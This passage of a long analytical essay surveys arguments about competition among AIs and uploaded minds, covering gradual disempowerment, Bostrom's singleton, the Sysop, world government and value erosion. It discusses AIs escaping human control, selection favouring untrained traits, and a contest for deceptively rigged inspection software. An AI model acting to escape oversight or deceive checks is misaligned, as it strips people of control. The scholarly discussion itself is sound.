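Experiments lasting ten or 25 rounds can show which traits selection favors when the rules stay fixed. Over decades, people would notice some of the results and change the rules, as any customer of the arithmetic agents would. A short experiment may also understate what selection can do. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, only the prompts evolved, so the agents were limited to what the underlying model could already do. These experiments don't show whether AIs that can redesign themselves would escape human control after a thousand generations. They do provide some evidence that selection among AIs is more than a metaphor and that it can affect traits other than those people pay for.

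### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever lied or sought power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that step-by-step progress in AI could erode human influence over the systems society relies on, without a sudden takeover or any single great technical advance.

Drago and Laine argue, by comparison with oil states, that governments have less reason to look after people whose work they don't need. A government that cares only about its budget might spend 10 million a year on a clinic because healthier workers earn more and pay an extra 12 million in tax. If machines then took over most of the work and the extra tax fell to 1.2 million, the government would close the clinic, even if nobody in office had anything against the patients. Similarly, a firm that sells mainly to other automated firms loses little by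 ignoring ordinary shoppers. Citizens may still have votes, but a government with robot soldiers can more easily ignore an election.

Hendrycks is concerned with which AIs get copied. In the clinic example, the AIs can remain perfectly obedient while different budgets and business plans come to succeed. Inspecting the AIs better would not help, because nothing would be wrong with them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches a version in which people lose their jobs to AI until they can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after companies had built the AIs, from managing how society uses them and making sure people's needs are met.

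*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while tax offices, hospitals and armies still needed large human staffs, people would keep much of their bargaining power.

Another reason for doubt is that rich countries spend huge sums on retired people whose labour they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote and partly because voters care about their parents. But those countries still depend on younger workers, who expect to retire themselves. Under full automation, governments would not need the younger workers either.

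## What could stop competition from deciding the future

Selection favours whatever does well under the prevailing conditions, and people can change some of those conditions. In the second half of *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom supposes that evolution leads by default to one of his two bleak scenarios, and asks how people might change the conditions to avoid it.

One response is to do nothing, on the grounds that the fitter agents deserve to win. Bostrom replies that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. He also rejects fatalism, arguing that although evolution made us, no principle prevents us from interfering with its future course.

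### Keeping dangerous agents from appearing

If people tried to prevent any agent devoted purely to spreading from ever existing, copying errors would be the easy part of the problem. An upload can check a copy against the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt the control systems of self-copying machines so that almost any random change would break them.

But new kinds of agent can arise without copying errors. Uploads who combine modules from several minds may change in ways that nobody predicted, and so may someone who enhances her memory or simply grows up and meets new ideas. Bostrom thinks that ruling this out may require a completely static society, with no personal experiments and no social change, which he considers undesirable in itself.

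A worse problem is that the founding population would already be mixed. Some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and one such person would be enough. Bostrom sees no way to remove such people that is both practical and ethical, so he gives prevention a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

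### Changing what pays

Bostrom's main remedy is to change agents' surroundings, including laws, taxes and other people's attitudes, so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest in at least some niches. He objects to calling this help for the weak, because a society's rules partly determine who is strong in it.

A government could ban the outsourcing of mental work, but it would lose the benefits where outsourcing is most useful. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind that people value. Suppose outsourcers earn 10 per cent a year and reinvest all of it, while eudaemonic agents spend a little on living well and grow by 9 per cent. If each group owns 100, a 5 per cent tax on the outsourcers' earnings transfers 0.5 a year to the eudaemonic agents, and both groups grow by 9.5 per cent. If the outsourcers earned 18 per cent instead, the tax would have to be 25 per cent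 to equalise growth.

He cares about the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, so he does not want to drive out every agent that lacks eudaemonic values. Robots that owned property and felt nothing might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of the world's wealth while increasing the amount those agents had.

### Would a free market do the same?

People who value a eudaemonic life can pay for it themselves, just as they take holidays without a tax on investment to persuade them. Bostrom gives three reasons for doubting that the market would be enough without the tax.

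Property may not be secure. Powerful agents could rob the eudaemonic ones in a coup or in a long series of small raids, or they could persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Some theft would go the other way, but he expects the more productive side to gain on balance.

Eudaemonic agents may also lose their values over time. Suppose one in 1,000 does so in each generation and nobody acquires those values. After 1,000 generations, 37 per cent of the group still have them, and after 5,000 fewer than 1 per cent do. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" to slow this loss. Before an upload alters her mind, she gives a trusted friend, or a copy of herself, the power to undo the change if it altered her in ways she would not have approved of beforehand.

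Finally, people may free ride on each other's efforts to preserve eudaemonic agents. Suppose a million people each place a value of 1,000 on the existence of eudaemonic agents in the distant future, and a contribution of 100 from everybody would secure it. If one person's contribution raises the chance of success by one in a million, it is worth only a thousandth of a unit to her, so she keeps her money. Everyone else does the same, and the eudaemonic agents disappear, although everyone would have been better off if all had paid. However, people who cared about strangers even a fifth as much as about themselves would contribute, so the problem is less serious than it looks if some altruism survives.

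The leak is the hardest of the three for Bostrom's remedy to handle because it affects governments as well as markets. Officials who stopped valuing eudaemonic life would stop collecting the tax.

### The detour through war

Bostrom considers what would happen if property rights broke down and agents fought over resources. He thinks the less efficient kind of agent could survive because agents can form alliances, though an ecologist might expect it to die out. Each alliance would probably include both eudaemonic and other agents. If technology allowed agents to bind themselves permanently to an alliance, rival coalitions would bid for agents who had not yet joined. Some eudaemonic agents might then get good terms that the eventual winner could never break.

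Efficiency does not decide everything, because a less efficient group can gain power by joining an alliance. A small party in a parliament can win large concessions for its votes when two larger parties are close to equal. But it must have something to offer, and a coalition may not need allies who spend their time on music and conversation. A war between alliances would also waste lives and resources, even if nobody used a weapon that killed everyone. Since the winning alliance would in effect govern the world, Bostrom argues that it would be better to create such an authority without the war.

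### Why one country could not do it alone

If one country adopts the 5 per cent tax and grows by 9.5 per cent a year, while a neighbour full of outsourcers grows by 10 per cent without it, the first country's wealth falls to half its neighbour's after about 152 years. Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear between countries instead of between individuals. Countries that foresaw this might drop the tax early, so the damage could begin long before any country was overrun.

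But like the group that spent part of its growth on cathedrals, the first country would still be getting richer. It would lose only if its neighbour could take what it had, or if both wanted something in fixed supply. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control evolution is true only if a slower-growing power can't defend itself.

A singleton avoids the difficulty because it has no external rivals to outgrow it, but it would still have to prevent rivals from forming inside it. Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, and perhaps a ban on creating the most dangerous kinds of agent.

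The word can suggest a single ruler, but Bostrom's list of possible forms is much wider:

- a democratic world government
- a world dictatorship
- an extremely powerful and benevolent machine
- a stable alliance of leading powers
- a moral code so widely shared that people enforce it themselves

A singleton could leave daily life mostly alone and allow experiments, as long as it kept the ability to step in later. Distance would make stepping in harder if the singleton spread through space. Bostrom suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws and to build only successors who share that desire. The singleton could postpone colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably.

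He gives some reasons to think a singleton might arise. Better surveillance or lie detection would make agreements easier to check, a series of disasters might persuade countries to unite, and political units have tended to grow throughout history.

Bostrom concedes that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might last. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that rulers would find "avoid all change" easier to follow than a rule that requires them to work out which changes threaten them. The lack of rivals that lets a good singleton protect what people value would keep a bad one in power just as well. Bostrom therefore treats whether anyone should promote a singleton now as a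 separate question.

### The Sysop

Members of the mailing lists had already been discussing a machine that would fill this role. They called it the "Sysop", short for system operator. Its best-known advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, which studied how to make advanced AI benevolent. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) mentions a superintelligence acting as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. One of his short summaries of friendly behaviour included eliminating "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

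Critics feared that the Sysop would be a tyrant. Brian Atkins (2001), in *Re: Stem Cell Debate*, answered that it would not force anyone to change their mind or live in a particular way. Some people might form governments under its protection, while others lived entirely as they pleased.

Jim Fehlinger worried that a machine that had to protect everyone for ever might, over time, go wrong in some way nobody had foreseen. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program the machine to be a Sysop. A friendly superintelligence would take on the role because it had decided that this was the best way to be friendly, and he thought only a wildly implausible catastrophe could break the arrangement. The arrangement would then depend on whether the machine was friendly in the first place. His *Creating Friendly AI* advises designers to assume that nobody could forcibly restrain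 such a machine, so they might get no second chance if they gave it the wrong goals.

A Sysop that only prevented violence would not stop selection either. Wilson, who treated Bostrom's singleton and the Sysop as the same thing, pointed out in 2004 that meaningful competition would continue under a singleton unless it separated minds that have subjective experience from minds that lack it. Hanson's copied lawyer takes over her profession by accepting lower pay, without attacking anyone, so a Sysop that protected everyone's freedom would have to let her.

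To steer evolution, the Sysop would have to tax or limit copying, which would prevent some people from living as they wanted. Its defenders could answer that a cap on copies is a mild restriction that ordinary governments might also impose. That may be right, but a cap is still more restrictive than what Atkins described.

*What I Think, If Not Why*, a later post by Yudkowsky, describes a less permanent arrangement. A benevolent superintelligence would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish once nobody needed it. He added that this was only his guess and that he would not program this outcome into the AI. If the AI did vanish, competition could start again unless the rules enforced themselves.

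### How a world government might come about

According to Assadi, a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future. These conditions overlap with Bostrom's list, since he would count a stable enough alliance as a singleton.

Assadi's world government would have a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere that humanity or its successors lived. It could use that power to forbid practices that bring an advantage now but that people don't want in the long run. He thinks the history of life gives some support for expecting such a government. Single cells came before simple animals, and simple animals before herds and colonies. Among people, bands gave way to villages, empires and a connected world economy. But no government has ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny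 part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

Countries might hand over power voluntarily. Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into one global elite that could gradually become a kind of government. But existing world bodies mostly lack force. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it thinks are building weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it can't send an army. Assadi warns against looking only at institutions that already exist. Someone in the year 600 who wondered which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have studied the Persians and the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam.

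The other route is conquest. Britain went from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent because it industrialised first. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95. But Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15 per cent to about 75. Reaching 95 per cent would require a relative gain of more than a hundredfold.

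One country could make such a gain if self-improving AI sped up its growth long before it sped up growth elsewhere. If several countries sped up together, none would get far enough ahead. A large economy also doesn't guarantee victory. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the guns aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. A country that learned to block nuclear missiles while others could not might conquer the world without being unusually rich.

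### Agreements without a government

Many groups manage shared resources without a ruler. Assadi takes an example from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied such groups. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched each other and needed no outside police. Countries have sometimes cooperated in a similar way, as when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

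These cases are encouraging, but limiting the copying of minds would be harder. Rule-breaking was easy to see in Alanya, where a fisher could tell who was in his place that morning. Countries could also give up ozone-destroying chemicals without falling behind permanently, whereas the reason to fear unlimited copying is that those who refuse to do it may never catch up.

#### Information and trust

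Agreements often fail because the parties disagree about their relative strength. Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and the stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning. On average, the stronger country would gain 50 from war and the weaker 30, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave the stronger one between 50 and 70. But if each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 from fighting, and no division of the land can give both that much.

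Better technology could help. Countries might use cryptography to prove what weapons they have without revealing where those weapons are, and reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader is. But Assadi notes that technology might improve deception just as much.

Even countries that agree about their chances in a war may not trust each other. If the stronger country receives 60 per cent of the land and this raises its chance of winning a later war to 80 per cent, it can then demand at least 70 per cent of the land. The weaker country may prefer to fight while its chances are better. Assadi discusses treaties under which each side deposits a large sum that it loses if it cheats. This should work well when there is little to gain by cheating, but a permanent lead over everyone else might be worth more than any deposit.

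Rivals might also build robots together to enforce their treaties, if each could be sure that the other had not tampered with the design. A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard it is to be sure of this. Entrants had to write software for nuclear inspectors that looked correct but would accept fake warheads as real, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it never had. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead.

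Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to solve the trust problem by showing each other their code. If they are right, coordination might be easy and an evolutionary future very unlikely. Assadi is not fully convinced, because if those systems resemble today's, their code may be about as hard to read as a brain.

#### The case that regulation will fail

The political scientist McIntosh (2010) is much more pessimistic. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, he considers it virtually certain that regulation of technologies that enhance human bodies and minds would fail. He expects these technologies to create a security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, and everybody ends up less safe. Each country would fear that others were secretly improving their soldiers and workers, and firms would fear the same of their competitors. Countries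 with weak rules could attract customers as tax havens do now, and bans might only drive the trade underground, as they have with drugs.

He also doubts that making people gentler would solve the problem. Unless everybody accepted the change, those who refused would have the advantage, and the people in charge of taming everyone else would probably compete with one another.

McIntosh's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than "virtually certain". He cites a 2004 survey of thirty countries in which no two had the same rules on stem-cell research, but Assadi notes that very different countries have similar rules on human cloning. Countries seem able to agree about some enhancements and not others. McIntosh himself writes that the Cold War powers slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. His argument is strongest for small, cheap technologies that a hobbyist could use at home, and weaker for large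 lineages of uploads, which would be hard to hide.

#### Would future people want the same things?

If everyone wanted the same future, there would be little to negotiate. Assadi considers several ways people's wishes might converge. Richer people gain less from each extra dollar, so they may be less willing to risk a fight for more. Political opponents may disagree mostly about facts, which better social science could settle. If there are moral truths, future people might discover them. Even if there are none, people who thought carefully about their values might end up with similar ones.

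*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) suggests a related idea, the "strong convergence hypothesis". If there were a sound reason not to colonise space indiscriminately, every superintelligence might find it and persuade its government, so all advanced civilisations would make the same choice.

Assadi stresses that none of this is certain. The point about wealth describes present human psychology, and selection could favour agents who never feel they have enough. Convergence would also help only if it were on the right aim. If everyone came to want growth above all, they would still fight over who got to grow.

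### Being safe enough to ignore rivals

The third condition, strong defence, requires no agreement. A group that can defend itself well enough can live as it likes and leave its neighbours to compete. Assadi suggests a possible precedent in the Andaman Islanders, foragers in the Indian Ocean whom farmers could not reach until navigation improved.

The precedent also shows the weakness of this kind of safety. The islanders had not created their protection and could not keep it once other people had better ships. A society that relied on its defences would need them to hold against every weapon invented later.

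Space may offer more lasting protection. Its distances favour a defender, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, so that no weapon could cross between them. Anyone hoping to benefit would have to survive the competition until then, and Assadi doubts whether people would give up present consumption for benefits so far away. This isolation would also not stop competition within each group of galaxies.

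### Would a protected society decay?

Hanson doubts that societies stay healthy without competition. Assadi mentions Hanson's observation that firms, software and legal systems seem to "rot" as they age, much as organisms do, and that a world government without rivals might rot too.

In recent essays on what he calls cultural drift, Hanson applies a similar worry to present-day societies. The world once had many small cultures, and famine, disease and war tended to eliminate those with harmful customs. Now a few large cultures dominate, and peace and wealth protect them from the results of their mistakes. Their values keep changing, but selection no longer does much to correct the changes. Hanson's main evidence is that birth rates in most rich countries have fallen too low to maintain their populations. If this continues, he expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to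 replace the dominant culture.

Suppose one such group has a million members and doubles every 25 years, while the other 8 billion people halve in number every 75 years. The two populations would be equal after about 243 years, at around 840 million each. Both trends would have to last that long, which is far from certain. Fertile groups lose members to the surrounding culture, and their birth rates may fall as they get richer, as happened in Catholic Italy and Spain.

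Hanson also judges a culture by how well it maintains itself. By that standard, a society whose members live long, interesting lives and have few children is in decline, though its members may not regret much about it. But he has found a gap in the case for protection, because defences against outsiders don't prevent selection within a society. A world government would contain everybody, including the fastest-growing groups.

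A government could respond by changing incentives, as Bostrom proposed, perhaps with generous support for parents. But the officials who designed the policy would belong to the culture that was drifting. Assadi describes a more drastic safeguard, in which AI systems enforce the rules. These systems need not age or die, they could keep exact copies of their original goals, and their owners could reset any that had drifted. This might stop drift altogether, but it would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

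### How likely is it that nothing works?

Assadi offers a way to turn opinions about his three conditions into a probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither).

Someone who gives these the values 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 18 per cent or more. The figure is a minimum because a world government could exist and still fail to stop competition. Assadi notes that it should be lower if humanity might die out first. A 10 per cent chance of extinction would reduce it to about 16 per cent.

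Assadi makes clear that the calculation assumes an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Anyone who doubts this also has to estimate the chance of an evolutionary future with none of the conditions and the chance with at least one.

| Chance if all three are absent | Chance if at least one is present | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 26% |
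| 50% | 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% |

There are good reasons to put the first number below 100 per cent. Competition could be too weak or too changeable to push the world in any particular direction. Assadi himself observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. Patient people might also compete successfully and then use what they won as they had always intended, so the future would be close to what they would have chosen.

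Assadi wants to show that only someone with very confident beliefs can dismiss an evolutionary future, but the formula supports this less strongly than it seems to. A person who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance, even after the earlier ones have failed, gets a minimum chance of an evolutionary future of only 0.8 per cent, and 80 per cent is not extreme confidence. The later figures are hard to justify, though. If countries have failed to form a world government because they distrust each other, the same distrust will probably get in the way of a treaty.

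People who take the danger seriously may not be able to do much about it. Assadi points out that the more strongly competition governs history, the less reason there is to think that a decision to stop it would succeed. He also warns that an attempt could make other outcomes more likely, and he thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government. Suppose a campaign for world government cut the chance of an evolutionary future from 18 to 15 per cent but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by two percentage points. The campaign would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than one and a half times as bad as an evolutionary future.

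## How bad a future nobody chose would be

Deciding whether to risk a world tyranny to prevent an evolutionary future requires some idea of how bad that future would be. Assadi leaves this question to later work and notes that futurists disagree about it. His definition allows an unchosen future to be good, since the dominant actors might have chosen something terrible. Suppose a handful of tyrants rule the world and all want to keep their subjects as serfs forever, but competition forces them to educate and free their workers. None of them wanted this future, but it is much better than the one they would have agreed on.

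An unchosen future is likely to be bad only if the fittest ways of life are often not the best ones. Assadi grants that fitness and goodness may be related, since the world contains many good things and is largely the result of evolutionary processes. But they are different properties, and he thinks it would be strange to assume they correlate perfectly without further argument.

Suppose there are 1,000 ways for a civilisation to live, that their fitness and goodness both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between the two is 0.5. The best way of life will be about 3.2 standard deviations better than average, and the fittest will typically be about 1.6 better. So competition does much better than a random draw, but only half as well as a perfectly informed chooser. Real choosers would know much less. Assadi admits that choosing the future would take a lot of knowledge about long-run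 consequences, which people may never have. If the correlation between their judgements and actual goodness were also only 0.5, they would do no better by choosing than by leaving the outcome to competition.

Winning does not make the winner worthy, though some people may feel that it does. Bostrom suspects that few would say so openly, but that the idea survives as deference to a "natural order". He tries to dispel it with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. Unlike mindless germs, the uploads or machines that displace us might be wiser and happier than we are, but then those qualities would make them worthy, and we would have to check that they had them. Fitness also depends on the environment, and nobody would say that adding a chemical to Spiegelman's test tube made the resistant RNA worthier.

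### Hard lives that people are glad to have

Hanson gives the most favourable account of a crowded, competitive future. Income per copy would fall, but he argued in 1994 that this would not be bad from the copies' point of view. By copying themselves, they would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents prefer having children to a life of leisure.

Bryan Caplan made a similar point on Econlib (2009) about Hanson's forecasts. He argued that our descendants would slave for hungry children because they cared about children much more than we do, not because anyone forced them to, and that an unusual descendant who wanted a different life could still afford one. This argument works well for whoever decides to make the copies, but less well for a copy that starts life owing the price of its hardware.

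Caplan was harsher about *The Age of Em* in a post on Econlib (2016). Hanson reminds readers that almost all animals live near subsistence, as almost all humans did until a few centuries ago and a billion people do today. Caplan asks whether hearing this would make a middle-class American feel better about her child's poverty. It would not, but Hanson only has to show that such lives are worth living, not that they are as good as hers. Caplan also thinks Hanson greatly overstates how well ems would live when he says they need not suffer hunger or pain.

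According to the summary of *The Age of Em*, most ems are temporary copies. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, quotes Hanson's defence of deleting them. He compares them with software, where erasing the last copy of a valuable program is a great loss but erasing one of many is a small one. The reviewer questions this comparison. It is convincing if the copy cares about its whole family of copies and loses only a few hours of memory, but a copy that cares about its own future loses all of that future.

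Uploads' agreement to be copied is weaker evidence about their welfare than it seems. Suppose 1,000 people consider making copies who will do nothing but work, and all the copies would be miserable. If 999 people foresee this and refuse, while one misjudges it and agrees, every copy will come from the person who was wrong. Hanson could reply that the copies would soon discover they were miserable and stop making more. But he expects selection to favour those who "value life even when life is hard", and people can value a life that contains more suffering than pleasure. Whether such a life is good for them depends on whether welfare is about how life feels or what people want.

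Some copies might be made to work without ever having agreed to it. Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He also thought that someone might use torture to change uploads' values, trying again from the same starting point until it worked, though he suspected that people's values vary enough to make this unnecessary. His defence of upload poverty therefore assumes a society that can protect uploads from theft and coercion.

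### A million rich lives or a billion poor ones

In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hughes asked Hanson whether he accepted the "repugnant conclusion", the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Hanson answered that it had never seemed repugnant to him. He appreciated that others had created him and thought they deserved praise for it.

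Suppose that a welfare score of zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A billion people at 1 | 1,000 million | 1 |
| A billion people at −1 | −1,000 million | −1 |
| A million at 100 and a billion at 1 | 1,100 million | 1.1 |

A billion poor lives scoring 1 each have ten times the total welfare of a million rich lives scoring 100 each, but only a hundredth of the average. If the poor lives score −1 instead, the rich lives are better by both measures.

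Scores of 1 and −1 are only two points apart on a scale where the rich score 100, so someone who judges a future by its total score has to know quite precisely how an upload's ordinary day feels. If the billion uploads have a 55 per cent chance of scoring 1 each and a 45 per cent chance of scoring −1 each, their expected total is 100 million, the same as that of the million rich people.

The last row is closest to Hanson's prediction, since ordinary humans retire in comfort and the uploads are additional people. Nobody is worse off than in the first row and a billion people have lives worth living, yet the average falls from 100 to 1.1. It seems odd to call this a disaster. Averages also give strange results when everyone is miserable. If everyone scored −10, adding people who scored −5 would raise the average.

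Hughes preferred to seek the greatest happiness for whoever will exist, with no duty to bring anyone into existence. This view avoids the repugnant conclusion and fits the common feeling that nobody is harmed by not being born. But it offers little help to a government choosing between a policy that leads to a million rich uploads and one that leads to a billion poor ones, because the choice determines who will exist.

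### Would efficient workers enjoy their work?

Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, considers whether uploaded workers would be happy on balance. He warns against imagining how we would feel in their place, because their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In an unregulated economy, owners would choose whichever mood earned them the most, so the workers' happiness would depend on which mood was most productive.

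People's present happiness is a little encouraging. In surveys around the world, most people call themselves quite or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. If moderate happiness has been adaptive for human minds, it might be adaptive for similar minds in future. Bostrom considers this a weak inference, because a mood that helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not help altered uploads in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may also have spread because it was a sign of good health and standing, which would have left people happier than efficient work requires.

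Joyful workers might also be more prone to flights of fancy, and most employers might prefer workers who are sullen or anxious about avoiding mistakes. Bostrom imagines someone running in pain up a steep treadmill, whose next break will be her death in 49 years. He also describes a much better outcome, in which uploads need never be ill and virtual palaces and beaches could be cheap. If "joyful eagerness" turned out to be the best state for most jobs, their world could be close to paradise. He doesn't claim to know which outcome is more likely.

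If workers' mood makes no difference to output, there is some hope, because an owner who cared even slightly about his workers could make them happy without falling behind his rivals. But if misery raised output by 1 per cent, competition would favour owners who made their workers miserable. A few terrible jobs could also outweigh many pleasant ones. If nine workers in ten scored 1 for happiness and the tenth scored −20, the average would be −1.1.

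Bostrom suggests that someone should keep the power to intervene if things go badly, and that workers should have an "escape hatch" that lets them die if their lives become permanently worse than death. The escape hatch would be vulnerable in a competitive economy, because owners could save money by employing workers who would never use it, however much they suffered. He adds in a note that even a world of constantly contented workers might be objectionable for other reasons.

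### "A Disneyland with no children"

Competition might also produce workers who feel nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a society full of intricate and intelligent structures but without anyone whose welfare matters, and calls it "a Disneyland with no children". He had argued in 2004 that this would be a catastrophe because the machines that replaced us would feel nothing. Replacing humans with machines wouldn't be the problem in itself, since a mind made of silicon could matter just as much as one made of neurons. Companies and states are intricate too, yet most of us value them only for what they do for people, and we have no qualms about closing a company that is no use to anyone.

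On the welfare scale above, this society scores zero, which is worse than Hanson's poor but contented uploads and much better than the treadmill. It would score far higher if human owners were alive to enjoy what the machines produced. In another post on Econlib (2016), Caplan calls Hanson's scenario "very bright" because biological humans would enjoy immense prosperity. If the workers felt nothing, that prosperity would be enough to make the future good for as long as the humans kept it.

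Observers might find it hard to tell which of these worlds they were in. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that an upload would act exactly as if it had feelings, so many people would believe that it did. In *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 conversation with the research group Forethought, Carlsmith gives an argument for agreeing with them. If your brain turned out to be a computer made of gold, and engineers ran the same program on a silver one, the silver computer would behave the same way and report the same experiences. Nothing in the program would depend on which metal it ran on, so it would be strange if only the gold computer were conscious.

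Carlsmith doesn't regard this as proof, because a real brain may not be a computer in the same sense. Replacing neurons one by one with electronic parts may be physically impossible, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But he finds the usual arguments that only living tissue can be conscious much weaker. He estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's installed chips already had about as much computing power as four million human brains.

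In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Scott Alexander looks for hope even in the worst case, though he warns at the start that the essay ends in "total crackpottery". He agrees with Bostrom that extreme competition between minds that can edit themselves would remove love, art and perhaps consciousness. Eventually, tiny, very fast agents might act almost entirely by reflex, each always taking the most profitable action. To an outsider, a region full of them would look more like a part of space with its own laws of physics than like an economy.

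Ordinary physics produced life, so Alexander wonders whether these new laws might too. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, some patterns can copy themselves. Trade among the agents might create similar patterns, which could mutate, compete and eventually become intelligent. No agent would have to give up any profit, or even notice that it was part of a pattern. The new minds might study the economy as we study matter, without ever learning that it was made of agents.

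This is possible, but the Game of Life is not strong evidence for it. Its best-known self-copying patterns were designed by people, and a rule that permits such patterns may almost never produce them by chance. If a pattern lowered the profits of the agents composing it, competition would remove those agents, and the pattern would disappear with them. Alexander acknowledges that the new minds might fall into a Malthusian trap of their own. They could also suffer, so their arrival might make a world with a score of zero better or worse.

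He also considers whether the economy as a whole might come to resemble a mind, as an ant colony resembles an organism. People who share Bostrom's view of companies and states will doubt that such an economy would feel anything.

### If our own values came from selection

Hanson's 1994 paper suggests a different defence of an evolutionary future. He thought familiar human values, such as comfort, leisure and friendship, had suited our ancestors because they promoted population growth in their environments. If selection gave us our values, it seems arbitrary to call the next set it produces a corruption. A forager might have pitied modern office workers for sitting indoors all day taking orders from strangers, but few office workers would conclude that their lives were worthless.

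Carlsmith answers with a story about three fish. A small fish has created a middle-sized fish, which is now deciding whether to create a big one. The middle fish might reason that making bigger fish has gone well so far, since it led to the middle fish. But the big fish would eat the middle fish, so the middle fish should be glad the process got this far and stop there.

The story shows that the process that produced someone need not be good for them if it continues. It doesn't show that the world would be worse with the big fish in it, since the big fish might live better than either of the others. So the forager's pity should make us slower to condemn descendants just because they are strange to us. But it is no reason to worry less about Bostrom's Disneyland, where nobody would be left to find life worthwhile.

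Carlsmith expects the winners of a race through space to be very intelligent. Real locusts and cancers are poor long-term competitors because they don't plan ahead or build spaceships, while the winners would need to understand the universe extremely well. Their intelligence might also lead them to discover what is truly good, but he thinks that knowing moral truths would not be enough to make them act well. Correct mathematics helps people gain power because science needs it. If mistakes in some branch of mathematics brought power instead, strong enough selection would favour minds that made those mistakes, however clever they were otherwise. Similarly, selection could weaken the wish to do good, even in minds that knew what was good. If competition ended before that wish had disappeared, the winners might still act on it.

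In the same conversation, Carlsmith says he has become uncomfortable with calling some agents "locusts", his own term, because it implies they are pests to be destroyed. He would like any grand bargain over the future to include them where possible. He also considers present morality incoherent and badly applied, and hopes humanity will change deeply, perhaps even in its biology. He would like these changes to come from learning and reflection, but admits people have so far relied partly on competition to learn.

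### Value erosion as an existential risk

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life from Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the risk that competition might curtail that potential. Assadi stresses that a future could have some value and still count as a drastic loss of potential. If life today scored 1, the best possible future scored 1,000 and competition left us permanently in a future that scored 50, our descendants would be far better off than we are, but 95 per cent of the possible value would be lost.

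Competition would cause so large a loss only if the best futures were far better than merely good ones. Assadi thinks they could be, because possible futures differ enormously in how many people live and how well they live. In the bell-curve example, the fittest way of life fell 1.6 standard deviations short of the best. If each standard deviation multiplied value by ten, the fittest would typically be worth about a fortieth of the best. If each standard deviation added only a few per cent, the shortfall would be small.

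How bad such a future would be also depends on population ethics, so people who agree on every fact about it could still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. If Hanson is right that uploads' lives would be worth living, someone who judges by total welfare might see his crowded world as close to the best possible future, while someone who judges by average welfare would see it as severe value erosion.

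Even a serious risk may not be the best one to work on. Assadi measures how tractable value erosion is by

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, if people make an effort to prevent it).

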